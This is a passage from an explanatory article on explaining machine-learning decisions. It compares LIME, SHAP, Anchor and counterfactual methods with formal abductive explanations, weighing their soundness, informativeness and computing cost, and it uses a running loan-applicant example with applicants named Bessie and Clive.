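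The more telling evidence comes from experiments in which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used the explanation scores to predict whether increasing the feature would give a higher output than decreasing it, and whether moving it would change the output unusually strongly.

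SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and the model's plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on others they too did no better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. This experiment's version of LIME fitted a linear model to samples drawn around the input being explained, whereas LIME's default for tabular data samples much more widely and sorts values into bins.

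### Asking the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a feature that should be irrelevant affects the output by at least ε somewhere within a range of length δ. If the output can't change by more than L per unit, any such effect must extend over a stretch of some minimum width, and random queries will soon land on it. The method raises no false alarms, and after n queries it has found a real effect with a probability of

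1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. Tabular LIME makes 5,000 queries per explanation by default. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

This is practical advice for a developer. An applicant can't follow it unless the bank agrees to run the queries for her.

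### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question: does an explanation reveal anything substantial about the model beyond the prediction itself? They assume the reader already knows that the model belongs to some class F, such as decision trees. Two sets of models then matter:

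- F_predict contains the models in F that give the focal point the same output as the real model.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues measure the complexity of a set of models G by its Rademacher complexity,

Rₙ(G) = E[ sup over g in G of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ]

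Here z₁, …, zₙ are random inputs and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value is high if, whatever the random labels turn out to be, some model in G fits them well. An informative explanation therefore has to leave a set of models that is worse at fitting random labels, and ruling out a handful of odd models is not enough to do that.

| Explanation | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
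|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | Not informative | Informative for large enough n |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Not informative | Informative for large enough n |
| Anchor with precision 1 | Informative | Informative |
| Some input with the opposite prediction | Not informative | Informative for large enough n |
| The nearest input with the opposite prediction | Informative | Informative |

These results assume exact calculations and, mostly, continuous features. The SHAP proof works because the scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the focal point. Randomly drawn inputs with continuous features almost never share a value with it, so a deep enough tree can use tiny leaves to fit any labels on those inputs and still produce the required scores.

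The negative results don't apply if the developer discloses that the model is simple, for instance by stating a depth limit or a limit on how fast the output can change. They also don't apply if the explanation covers a region rather than a point. An anchor with a precision of 1 covers a region, and so does the nearest counterfactual, because every closer input must have the original prediction. Programs that search for counterfactuals usually stop at a close one without proving that it is the nearest.

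An anchor with a precision of 1 is a sound explanation, apart from exceptions with zero probability. Learning theory therefore also supports the logicians' strict standard, because a rule that covers a positive share of inputs and has no exceptions is informative however complex the model is.

However, an explanation that is "not informative" in this technical sense can still be useful for prediction. Bessie's income rule has a precision of 0.96, so anyone who guesses "approved" for a random applicant with that income will be right 96% of the time. The rule still counts as uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because Rademacher complexity is calculated using whichever model fits the sampled inputs best, including one whose few exceptions fall exactly on those inputs. In a bank's actual model, the exceptions don't depend on which inputs are sampled. Similarly, "without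 the arrears, you would have been approved" may tell Clive all he wanted to know, even though it gives the output for only one other input.

Some of the positive results are also weaker than they seem. Every real tree has a finite depth, so a depth limit always exists, but the proof for SHAP uses at least 2^K sampled inputs for trees of depth K, or about a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows whether an explanation carries information but not how much.

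They nevertheless conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for audits and for the EU's AI Act unless the developer adds information about the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion is reasonable for an auditor, who has to allow for any model the developer might have built. It is less compelling for someone who wants to predict how an ordinary trained model will treat the next applicant. Experiments are needed to find out whether the explanations help with that prediction.

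### Changing the top features, or keeping them

One experiment is to change a top-ranked feature and see whether the prediction flips, or to keep it and try to flip the prediction by changing the others. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, did both with programs that search for counterfactuals. They requested between one and eight different counterfactuals for each of 200 test inputs per dataset and defined

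necessity = share of the requested counterfactuals found by changing only this feature

sufficiency = share found when every feature may change − share found when this feature must keep its value

On *German-Credit*, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features from LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50%, and most were below 30%. Changing the 17 features outside the top three flipped the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero on *German-Credit* and *Adult-Income*, so keeping a top feature fixed hardly ever stopped the program from flipping the prediction.

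*LendingClub* was a partial exception because it includes a loan grade that the lender assigns to predict repayment. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE, the program that searches for varied counterfactuals.

The necessity figures understate the quality of the rankings. Changing a feature that has only two values can produce at most one counterfactual. Clearing Clive's arrears always reverses his decision, but if the program had to find eight different counterfactuals by changing that feature alone, the feature's necessity would be 1/8. Changing 17 features together can also, unsurprisingly, achieve more than changing one. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, which is better evidence of the rankings' quality. The main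 exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on *Adult-Income*, usually education.

The sufficiency measure has the same limitation as the solver audits, because the program searches for exceptions. For Bessie, it could keep her income the same and flip the prediction by adding a debt in arrears. Her income would then have a sufficiency of 0, even though its precision is 0.96.

A later test avoids some of these difficulties by counting changed predictions directly. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, studied models that predict whether drilling at a site will find oil or gas. To measure a feature's sufficiency, they take inputs with the opposite prediction to a reference input, give them the reference input's value for that feature, and find the share that switch to its prediction. In the imagined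 bank, 52 of every 100 applicants are declined. Giving those 52 Bessie's income would get 48 of them approved, a sufficiency of 92%. Giving them her clean record instead would get only two approved, a sufficiency of about 4%.

By this measure, some features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were less necessary or less sufficient than features ranked lower. Chowdhury and colleagues treat this as a test of the explanations' robustness. But the test compares scores for individual inputs with averages over many inputs, so some disagreement is to be expected even if both are right. The drilling data are proprietary, so others cannot repeat the test on them.

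### How far a feature has to move

An applicant may want to know not only which way to change a feature but by how much. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, test exactly this. Their method, CLEAR, first queries the model to find the smallest change to a single feature that flips the prediction. It then fits a regression near the focal point, uses the regression to estimate the same change, and compares the two:

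fidelity error = | estimated change − actual change |

In one of their examples, a neural network gives a patient a 69% probability of diabetes. With the patient's other values filled in, CLEAR's regression approximates the log-odds of diabetes as

−0.31g² + 1.73g − 0.04

where g is the glucose level in scaled units. The patient's level is 0.537. The prediction flips where the log-odds are zero, which White and d'Avila Garcez put at g = 0.025, so the estimated change is −0.512. The network itself flips after a change of −0.557, and the fidelity error is therefore 0.045.

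They ran CLEAR and LIME on 100 test inputs from each of five datasets and counted how many estimates had an error below 0.25.

| Method | Adult | Iris | Pima (diabetes) | Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR with the actual flips added to its data | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

Comparing the first and last rows is fairer, because in the middle row CLEAR's regression was fitted to data that already included the changes it had to estimate. Part of the improvement in that row therefore reflects a closer fit to known answers. LIME is still far behind when the first and last rows are compared, even though White and d'Avila Garcez turned off its binning, tripled its usual number of samples and tried several kernel widths.

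The *Credit* results show that an explanation can fit the model well and still be a poor guide to how an input should be changed. LIME's regressions explained about 70% of the variation in the model's output and put over 94% of the test inputs in the right class. But their estimates of the output were off by 8 percentage points on average, and a small error in the output can produce a large error in the estimated distance to the decision boundary. Only 12% of LIME's estimates of that distance were close enough.

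SHAP and Anchor don't appear in the table because neither gives such an estimate. A SHAP score compares predictions made with and without knowing a feature's value, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change if a salary rose from 32,000 to 35,000 dollars. An anchor describes where the prediction is likely to stay the same, not where it changes.

### A test with people

LIME may still get the direction right even though it estimates distance poorly. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk whether a model's output would increase if one of its two features increased. Each participant saw the input and the model's output, and all but a control group also saw an explanation. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it. Every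 question used a different model, so nobody could succeed by memorising one.

Chen and colleagues also trained software agents on the same task. The agents in the table had 1,000 practice examples. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of one function per feature, so it provides its own scores.

| Explanation | People's accuracy (20 per group) | Agents' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 99.7% |
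| SHAP | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 64.9% |
| GAM | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 63.5% |
| None | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 60.3% |

People with LIME did significantly better than each of the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from one another. The range for SHAP lies entirely below 50%, so some participants may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the scores rather than guessing. The range for LIME is wide because many participants learned how to use its scores but others did not.

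The design of the models explains SHAP's failure. Half of them approximate the function

y = (x₁ − a)² − (x₂ − b)² + 30

and the other half have the signs of both squares reversed. The numbers a and b vary from model to model, and the question is about x₂. In the version shown, the output rises with x₂ until x₂ reaches b and falls after that. If SHAP averages over the training range, from b − 5 to b + 5, the score of x₂ is

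25/3 − (x₂ − b)²

The score is 4.33 both two units below b, where the output is rising, and two units above b, where it is falling. Because the score depends on the distance from b but not on the side, it cannot be used to predict whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

A line fitted close to the focal point slopes upwards in the first case and downwards in the second, so the sign of LIME's coefficient gives the answer. This works only if LIME uses the feature's actual value. With the default quartile bins, b − 2 falls into the second bin and b + 2 into the third. The average output is the same in both bins, so LIME's coefficients would be too, and LIME would fail as SHAP did. The agents' near-perfect accuracy suggests that Chen and colleagues ran LIME without bins, as White and d'Avila Garcez did.

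### Why unsound feature lists can come with useful slopes

LIME's success in this task is compatible with its failures in the solver audits, because the two tests use different parts of its output. The earlier linear classifier predicts the positive class if −0.8f₁ + 2f₂ + 0.05 is above zero. A perfect LIME explanation consists of the coefficients −0.8 and 2. A reader can use these to work out the effect of any change. For example, raising f₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the result. The auditors instead reduced LIME's output to a statement such as "f₂ = 0.3", which is unsound and lacks the coefficient.

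A sound explanation can also fail to show what a changed input would do. For the input in that example, "f₁ = 0.0526" is a sound explanation, but it doesn't indicate what happens if f₁ rises. A bank that sends its customers only a list of features and values therefore omits the part of LIME's output that could have helped them predict the effect of a change, and keeps the part most likely to have a counterexample.

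Which method helps most also depends on the question. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, participants had to detect whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real age for 10% of high earners. Each question showed the explanations of 1,000 inputs as scatter plots. People with SHAP were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 48.0% for LIME and 40.7% for those who saw only the model's predictions. A SHAP score reflects how the model treats a value compared with the rest of the data, which helps people spot an age that the model treats strangely.

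A 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, whose results Chen and colleagues reproduce, also tested Anchor with people. Participants had to predict a model's output on tabular data. Their accuracy was 70.7% without explanations, 75.8% with Anchor and 81.9% with LIME, with margins of error of 7 to 9 points. LIME again scored higher than Anchor, whose explanations are meant to come closest to sufficient conditions, but the margins are too wide to settle which is better.

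## What explanations with guarantees cost

Sound explanations rule out the clash between Bessie and Clive, but they usually name more features than Anchor's rules, take longer to compute for some models, and require knowledge of how the model works internally. Researchers have proposed less demanding guarantees, some of which allow the clash again.

### Removing features one at a time

The deletion algorithm is the standard way to find an abductive explanation, and XPlainer, the tool behind the 2019 solver audit, uses it. The algorithm starts with a list of all the input's values, removes each one in turn, and puts it back if a solver finds that the prediction could then change. One pass is enough because later removals only widen the range of inputs that the list covers. A counterexample found after removing a value would therefore still be there at the end if that value were left out.

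Ignatiev and colleagues run the algorithm on a bear, using their zoo model with one question per class. The model uses only seven features, so the algorithm can drop the others immediately.

- **No feathers:** a bear with feathers would score 0.2853 for "bird", but giving milk scores 0.3615 for "mammal". The prediction can't change, so this feature goes.
- **Gives milk:** feathers are now free to vary, so the solver finds an animal with feathers and no milk, which the model classifies as a bird. This feature stays.
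- **Backbone, venom, fins, legs and tail:** as long as the animal gives milk, no other class can score more than 0.2853. All five go.

The explanation is "gives milk", after seven solver calls.

The order of removal can change the explanation. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) explained a network's predictions of handwritten digits by removing pixels from the top left to the bottom right. The algorithm could discard the early pixels because the later ones were still fixed, so the explanations consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. They concede that such an explanation is logically correct but may not give a user a reasonable hint about the prediction. When they started with the pixels furthest from the centre, they got different explanations that were just as sound.

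### Finding the shortest explanation

The deletion algorithm returns an explanation from which no feature can be removed, but a shorter explanation may exist. The 2018 paper uses a different algorithm to find the shortest one. For each counterexample, a sound explanation must include at least one feature whose value differs between the counterexample and the input, so the algorithm records the set of features that differ. It repeatedly picks the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every recorded set, then uses the solver to search for a counterexample to it.

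For Bessie's approval, the search might go like this:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Differences added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | an older applicant with arrears | age, record |
| age | an applicant of her age with arrears | record |
| record | a low earner without arrears | income |
| record and income | none | – |

The last candidate is sound. No sound explanation can be shorter, because every sound explanation has to hit all the sets on the list, and this candidate is the smallest set that does.

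Finding the shortest explanation is much harder than finding one by deletion. With n features, deletion needs at most n solver calls. Each call solves a problem in NP, which means that a counterexample is easy to verify but may be hard to find. Finding the shortest explanation can take exponentially many calls. The underlying question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. This combination of "there is" and "every" places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

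Checking for discrimination is similarly difficult. If a man's sex and his salary are each enough for approval, a bank can keep his sex out of the letter by removing it first when it computes the explanation. An auditor would have to check whether sex appears in any abductive explanation of the decision. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers written as a list of alternative conditions, but takes polynomial time for decision trees.

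### Models that are easy to explain

Finding one abductive explanation takes only polynomial time for some kinds of model, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers and certain logical circuits (Marques-Silva, 2024, *Logic-Based Explainability*).

In a decision tree, any counterexample must follow a path to a different prediction, so one can test a set of fixed feature values by checking whether they block each of those paths. A two-class naive Bayes classifier adds up a separate term for each feature, so one can find the worst value of each free feature independently.

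A monotonic classifier never moves to a lower class when a feature rises, so a higher income, for example, never hurts an applicant. Two queries are enough to test whether a set of feature values guarantees the prediction, one with all the other features at their lowest and one with them all at their highest. If the two predictions agree, every input in between gets the same prediction. An outsider could run this test without seeing inside the model if the bank could prove that the model was monotonic.

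Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees. Random forests, boosted trees and decision lists are harder still in the worst case, but solvers often handle them quickly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that computing a sound explanation of a random forest takes less time than running Anchor.

### Length and running time

The 2019 audit also measured the explanations' length, in average number of features, and the time they took, in average seconds per input. For minimal explanations, which are found by deletion, the time is how long XPlainer took to repair an unsound explanation.

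| Dataset (features) | Anchor length | Minimal length | Shortest length | LIME time | Anchor time | Minimal time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| compas (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
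| german (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

On four of the five datasets, computing a minimal sound explanation took no longer than running LIME. On *german*, it took about 13 times as long as LIME and 21 times as long as Anchor, and the explanation used four times as many features as Anchor's rule. The shortest explanations there used 2.7 fewer features on average but took over a minute per applicant to find. For some applicants, the explanation needed 15 features however long the search ran.

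Checking an existing explanation is faster because it takes only one solver call. Each check took an average of 0.17 seconds or less on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on *german*. A bank could therefore run Anchor first, check its rules, and repair only those that fail. On *lending*, where 97% of Anchor's rules were sound and minimal, the repairs would add very little computing time.

Later measurements favour the formal methods more. Yu and colleagues report these averages in milliseconds per explanation:

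| Model | Abductive explanation | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 | 3,755 | 42,555 | 3,800 |
| Boosted trees | 80 | 98 | 6 | 351 |
| Binarized neural networks | 196 | 15,607 | 183,058 | 11,384 |

The comparison slightly favors the formal method. Its program computed up to 20 explanations per input, and the reported time is the average over all of them, so any work they share counts only once. The models were also small, with 25 trees per class or at most 64 neurons in a layer. Still, the figures show that explanations with guarantees are not always slow to compute.

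### Access, encodings and neural networks

The solver needs a logical description of the model, and the right description depends on the kind of model. True-or-false variables are enough for decision lists and for random forests that vote by majority. Boosted trees also require arithmetic, because their scores are sums.

Ordinary neural networks are harder. Many of their neurons compute max(y, 0), where y is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Each of these neurons is either off, with output 0, or on, with output y. If the state of every neuron were known, finding a counterexample would be an easy linear problem. But 20 neurons have about a million combinations of states, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Solvers avoid trying most of these combinations, but sometimes too many remain.

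In experiments from 2018, explanations with guarantees took much longer to compute for larger inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues first explained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. The better of two solvers took less than a second on average, but the explanations kept about 60% of the features. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that only had to tell two handwritten digits apart, each explanation took about 53 seconds and contained 64% of the pixels on average, or roughly 500 of the 784. The search for a shortest explanation didn't finish within an hour for any image.

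Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider the need for a logical encoding more of a misconception than a limitation, since researchers have found encodings for most common models. They add that LIME, SHAP and Anchor also need something, namely data that represent the inputs the model will receive. This is a reasonable reply for a bank, but it doesn't help an applicant, who has neither the data nor the model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also acknowledge that neural networks remain difficult, and Marques-Silva's 2024 survey still describes medium and large networks as a challenge.

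A guarantee also depends on the program that computes the explanation having no errors. Marques-Silva reports a first method for certifying computed explanations, but it covers only monotonic classifiers.

### Allowing a few exceptions

One way to shorten explanations is to tolerate some counterexamples. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set of features S for which

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z has x's values on S ] ≥ δ

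With δ = 0.95, a probabilistic explanation resembles an anchor, except that one has to calculate the probability exactly, not estimate it from samples. It doesn't guarantee the prediction for each individual case, so Bessie's income would qualify as an explanation even though Clive is a counterexample. As with Anchor on tabular data, two people with opposite predictions can't receive the same probabilistic explanation if δ is above one half, unless their explanations use different distributions.

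The calculation is also harder than for a sound explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe finding the smallest such set as hard for NP^PP, a class of problems in which even testing a candidate can require counting inputs. Researchers have therefore settled for easier versions, which run in polynomial time on decision trees but give weak guarantees about the quality of the result.

The deletion algorithm can now keep unnecessary features, because fixing another feature can make the prediction less certain. For example, suppose a classifier has two independent features, each with ten equally likely values, including A. It outputs 1 if both features are A or neither is, and 0 otherwise. For the input (A, A), the prediction is 1. This prediction has probability 1 if both features are fixed, 0.1 if only one is, and 0.82 if neither is. With δ = 0.8, deletion keeps both features because removing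 either one lowers the probability to 0.1, even though the empty set would have been enough.

### Limiting the guarantee to nearby inputs

Another option is to guarantee the prediction only for inputs within a distance ε of the focal point. A counterexample is then an adversarial example (a small change to an input that alters the prediction) with some features held fixed. The deletion algorithm can therefore use existing programs that test networks for adversarial examples instead of a general solver. According to Marques-Silva, this has made explanations of complex networks considerably faster to compute.

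Each test can still take a lot of computation, and an MNIST digit needs up to 784 of them. In 2025, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduced the computation through abstraction and refinement. They first test a much smaller network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the test fails, they make the network larger and more accurate and try again. Their hardest test images were CIFAR-10 photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the method is progress on small image classifiers but is not yet ready for the largest commercial models.

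With a distance limit, opposite predictions can have the same explanation. One example is the classifier for which LIME repeated its scores, which outputs 1 if two numbers have the same sign. If each number can change by at most 1, then for the input (2.5, 0.5) the first number stays positive, but the second can become negative and flip the prediction. The explanation is therefore "the second number is 0.5". For (−2.5, 0.5), the prediction is the opposite, but the explanation is the same because again only the second number can change sign.

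If no input within distance ε changes the prediction, the minimal explanation is empty. An applicant far above the bank's threshold and one far below it could then both receive a letter with no reasons.

These explanations don't contradict each other if they include the focal point and the distance. No input can lie in both neighbourhoods and have the features named in both explanations, because the model would have to give it two different predictions. A letter that gives only the feature values leaves out the focal point and the distance, which make the explanations compatible.

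### Excluding impossible inputs

Background knowledge, meaning rules about which combinations of values can occur, shortens explanations without introducing a distance or a probability. If every husband is married, an explanation that includes "husband" doesn't need "married". On *adult*, Yu and colleagues found that such rules cut the average length of the shortest explanations from 7.5 features to 3.7 for decision lists, from 5.0 to 2.8 for boosted trees, and from 7.5 to 3.0 for binarized networks. Contrastive explanations became longer, because changing one feature often requires changing another to keep the combination possible.

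The guarantee no longer covers inputs that break a rule. Among inputs that obey all the rules, the same explanation can't support opposite predictions. But if two applicants are both recorded as unmarried husbands, "husband and unmarried" counts as a sound explanation of any decision about either of them, because no input that obeys the rules can be a counterexample. One could be approved and the other declined for the same reason. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted from data had exceptions among new inputs, so this can happen in practice.

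Shorter explanations can also mislead readers who don't know the background rules. Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, so it outputs 1 for a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. If, under these rules, a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0, then "c = 0" is a sound explanation on its own, even though c = 0 counts against the prediction.

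Yu and colleagues therefore also provide a method for listing the rules an explanation depends on. It removes the rules one at a time and keeps only those the explanation needs to hold, as the deletion algorithm does with features. The bank could print these rules in its letter, and an applicant who is an exception to one of them could object.

### Are sound explanations too long?

Supporters of formal methods accept that the explanations these methods produce can be too long for people to use. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper, whose title puts the limit on what people can hold in mind at seven items, plus or minus two. An average of nine features on *german* is at the top of that range, and 500 pixels are far above it.

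Sometimes, though, an explanation is long because of the model rather than the explanation method. If the shortest sound explanation of a refusal has nine features, any shorter list leaves out something that could have reversed the decision. A different explainer won't change that, so the bank can either tell the applicant that a shorter list is incomplete or use a model whose decisions have shorter explanations.

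Replacing exact values with ranges can make an explanation more informative without adding features. For the decision tree that outputs 0 when x₁ = 0 and x₃ ≠ 1, the explanation "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0" can become "x₁ = 0 and x₃ is 0 or 2". Marques-Silva calls these inflated explanations and notes that computing them has no higher computational complexity. In a loan letter, "an income of at least 50K" would tell an applicant more than "an income of 65K".

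### Useful falsehoods

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) questions whether an explanation has to be strictly true. Scientists use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make a theory simpler. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so leaving them out shows which factors matter.

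Other distortions do harm. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The simplification saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP should be judged by whether they distort anything that makes a difference for the purpose at hand, because falsehood alone is not a sufficient objection to them.

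One test Sullivan proposes is to remove the features that an explainer treats as irrelevant and see whether the model still makes the same decision. If "remove" means letting those features take any value, this is the soundness test. If the decision only has to stay the same with high probability, the test is close to measuring Anchor's precision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the removal test, but the solver audits come close. In Yu and colleagues' test without background knowledge, most of LIME's explanations failed, while 49% to 73% of SHAP's passed, depending on the kind of model.

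Sullivan too concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as idealisations if the aim is to isolate the features that cause a decision, partly because they don't reproduce the model's predictions closely enough and partly because others have manipulated them into hiding the most important feature. The defence therefore shows that an unsound explanation could be legitimate, but it doesn't show that these methods usually produce legitimate ones.

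The audience matters too. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law works mainly because its users know where it departs from reality. They know that it fails at high pressure and that they need another law there. A data scientist may know the comparable limits of a SHAP chart, but a loan applicant generally doesn't. An anchor is easier to defend in this respect, because the letter can state its threshold: "We approve at least 95% of applicants with your income." Clive wouldn't find that sentence absurd if he read it in Bessie's letter.

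### The case for guarantees when the stakes are high

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that formal explanations are the only viable option in high-risk settings. An unsound explanation looks just like a sound one, so the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is an exception. Ignatiev and colleagues add that explanations should reflect a model's real properties, because otherwise nobody can fully understand the model.

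Critics of black-box models, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommend using models that people can read directly instead. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that explanations read from these models can also be poor. The path to a decision tree's prediction often includes tests that aren't needed to guarantee it, and in their experience this often affects more than 80% of a tree's paths. But deletion is fast for trees, so a bank whose tree is accurate enough for its purposes can quickly remove the unnecessary conditions and send a sound explanation.

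The claim that formal explanations are the only viable option goes too far. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year needs a counterfactual more than a sufficient condition, and a developer looking for errors in the data may learn more from SHAP. But for somebody who wants to know which facts guaranteed a refusal, the argument for formal explanations is strong, and computing time is a poor reason to go without them for models like those in the 2019 audit. Even on *german*, running Anchor, checking its rule and repairing it took about ten seconds per applicant on average. For large neural networks, a bank can't yet get the same guarantee with a reasonable amount of computation. If it needs one, then before it starts making decisions it has to choose a model that a solver can handle.
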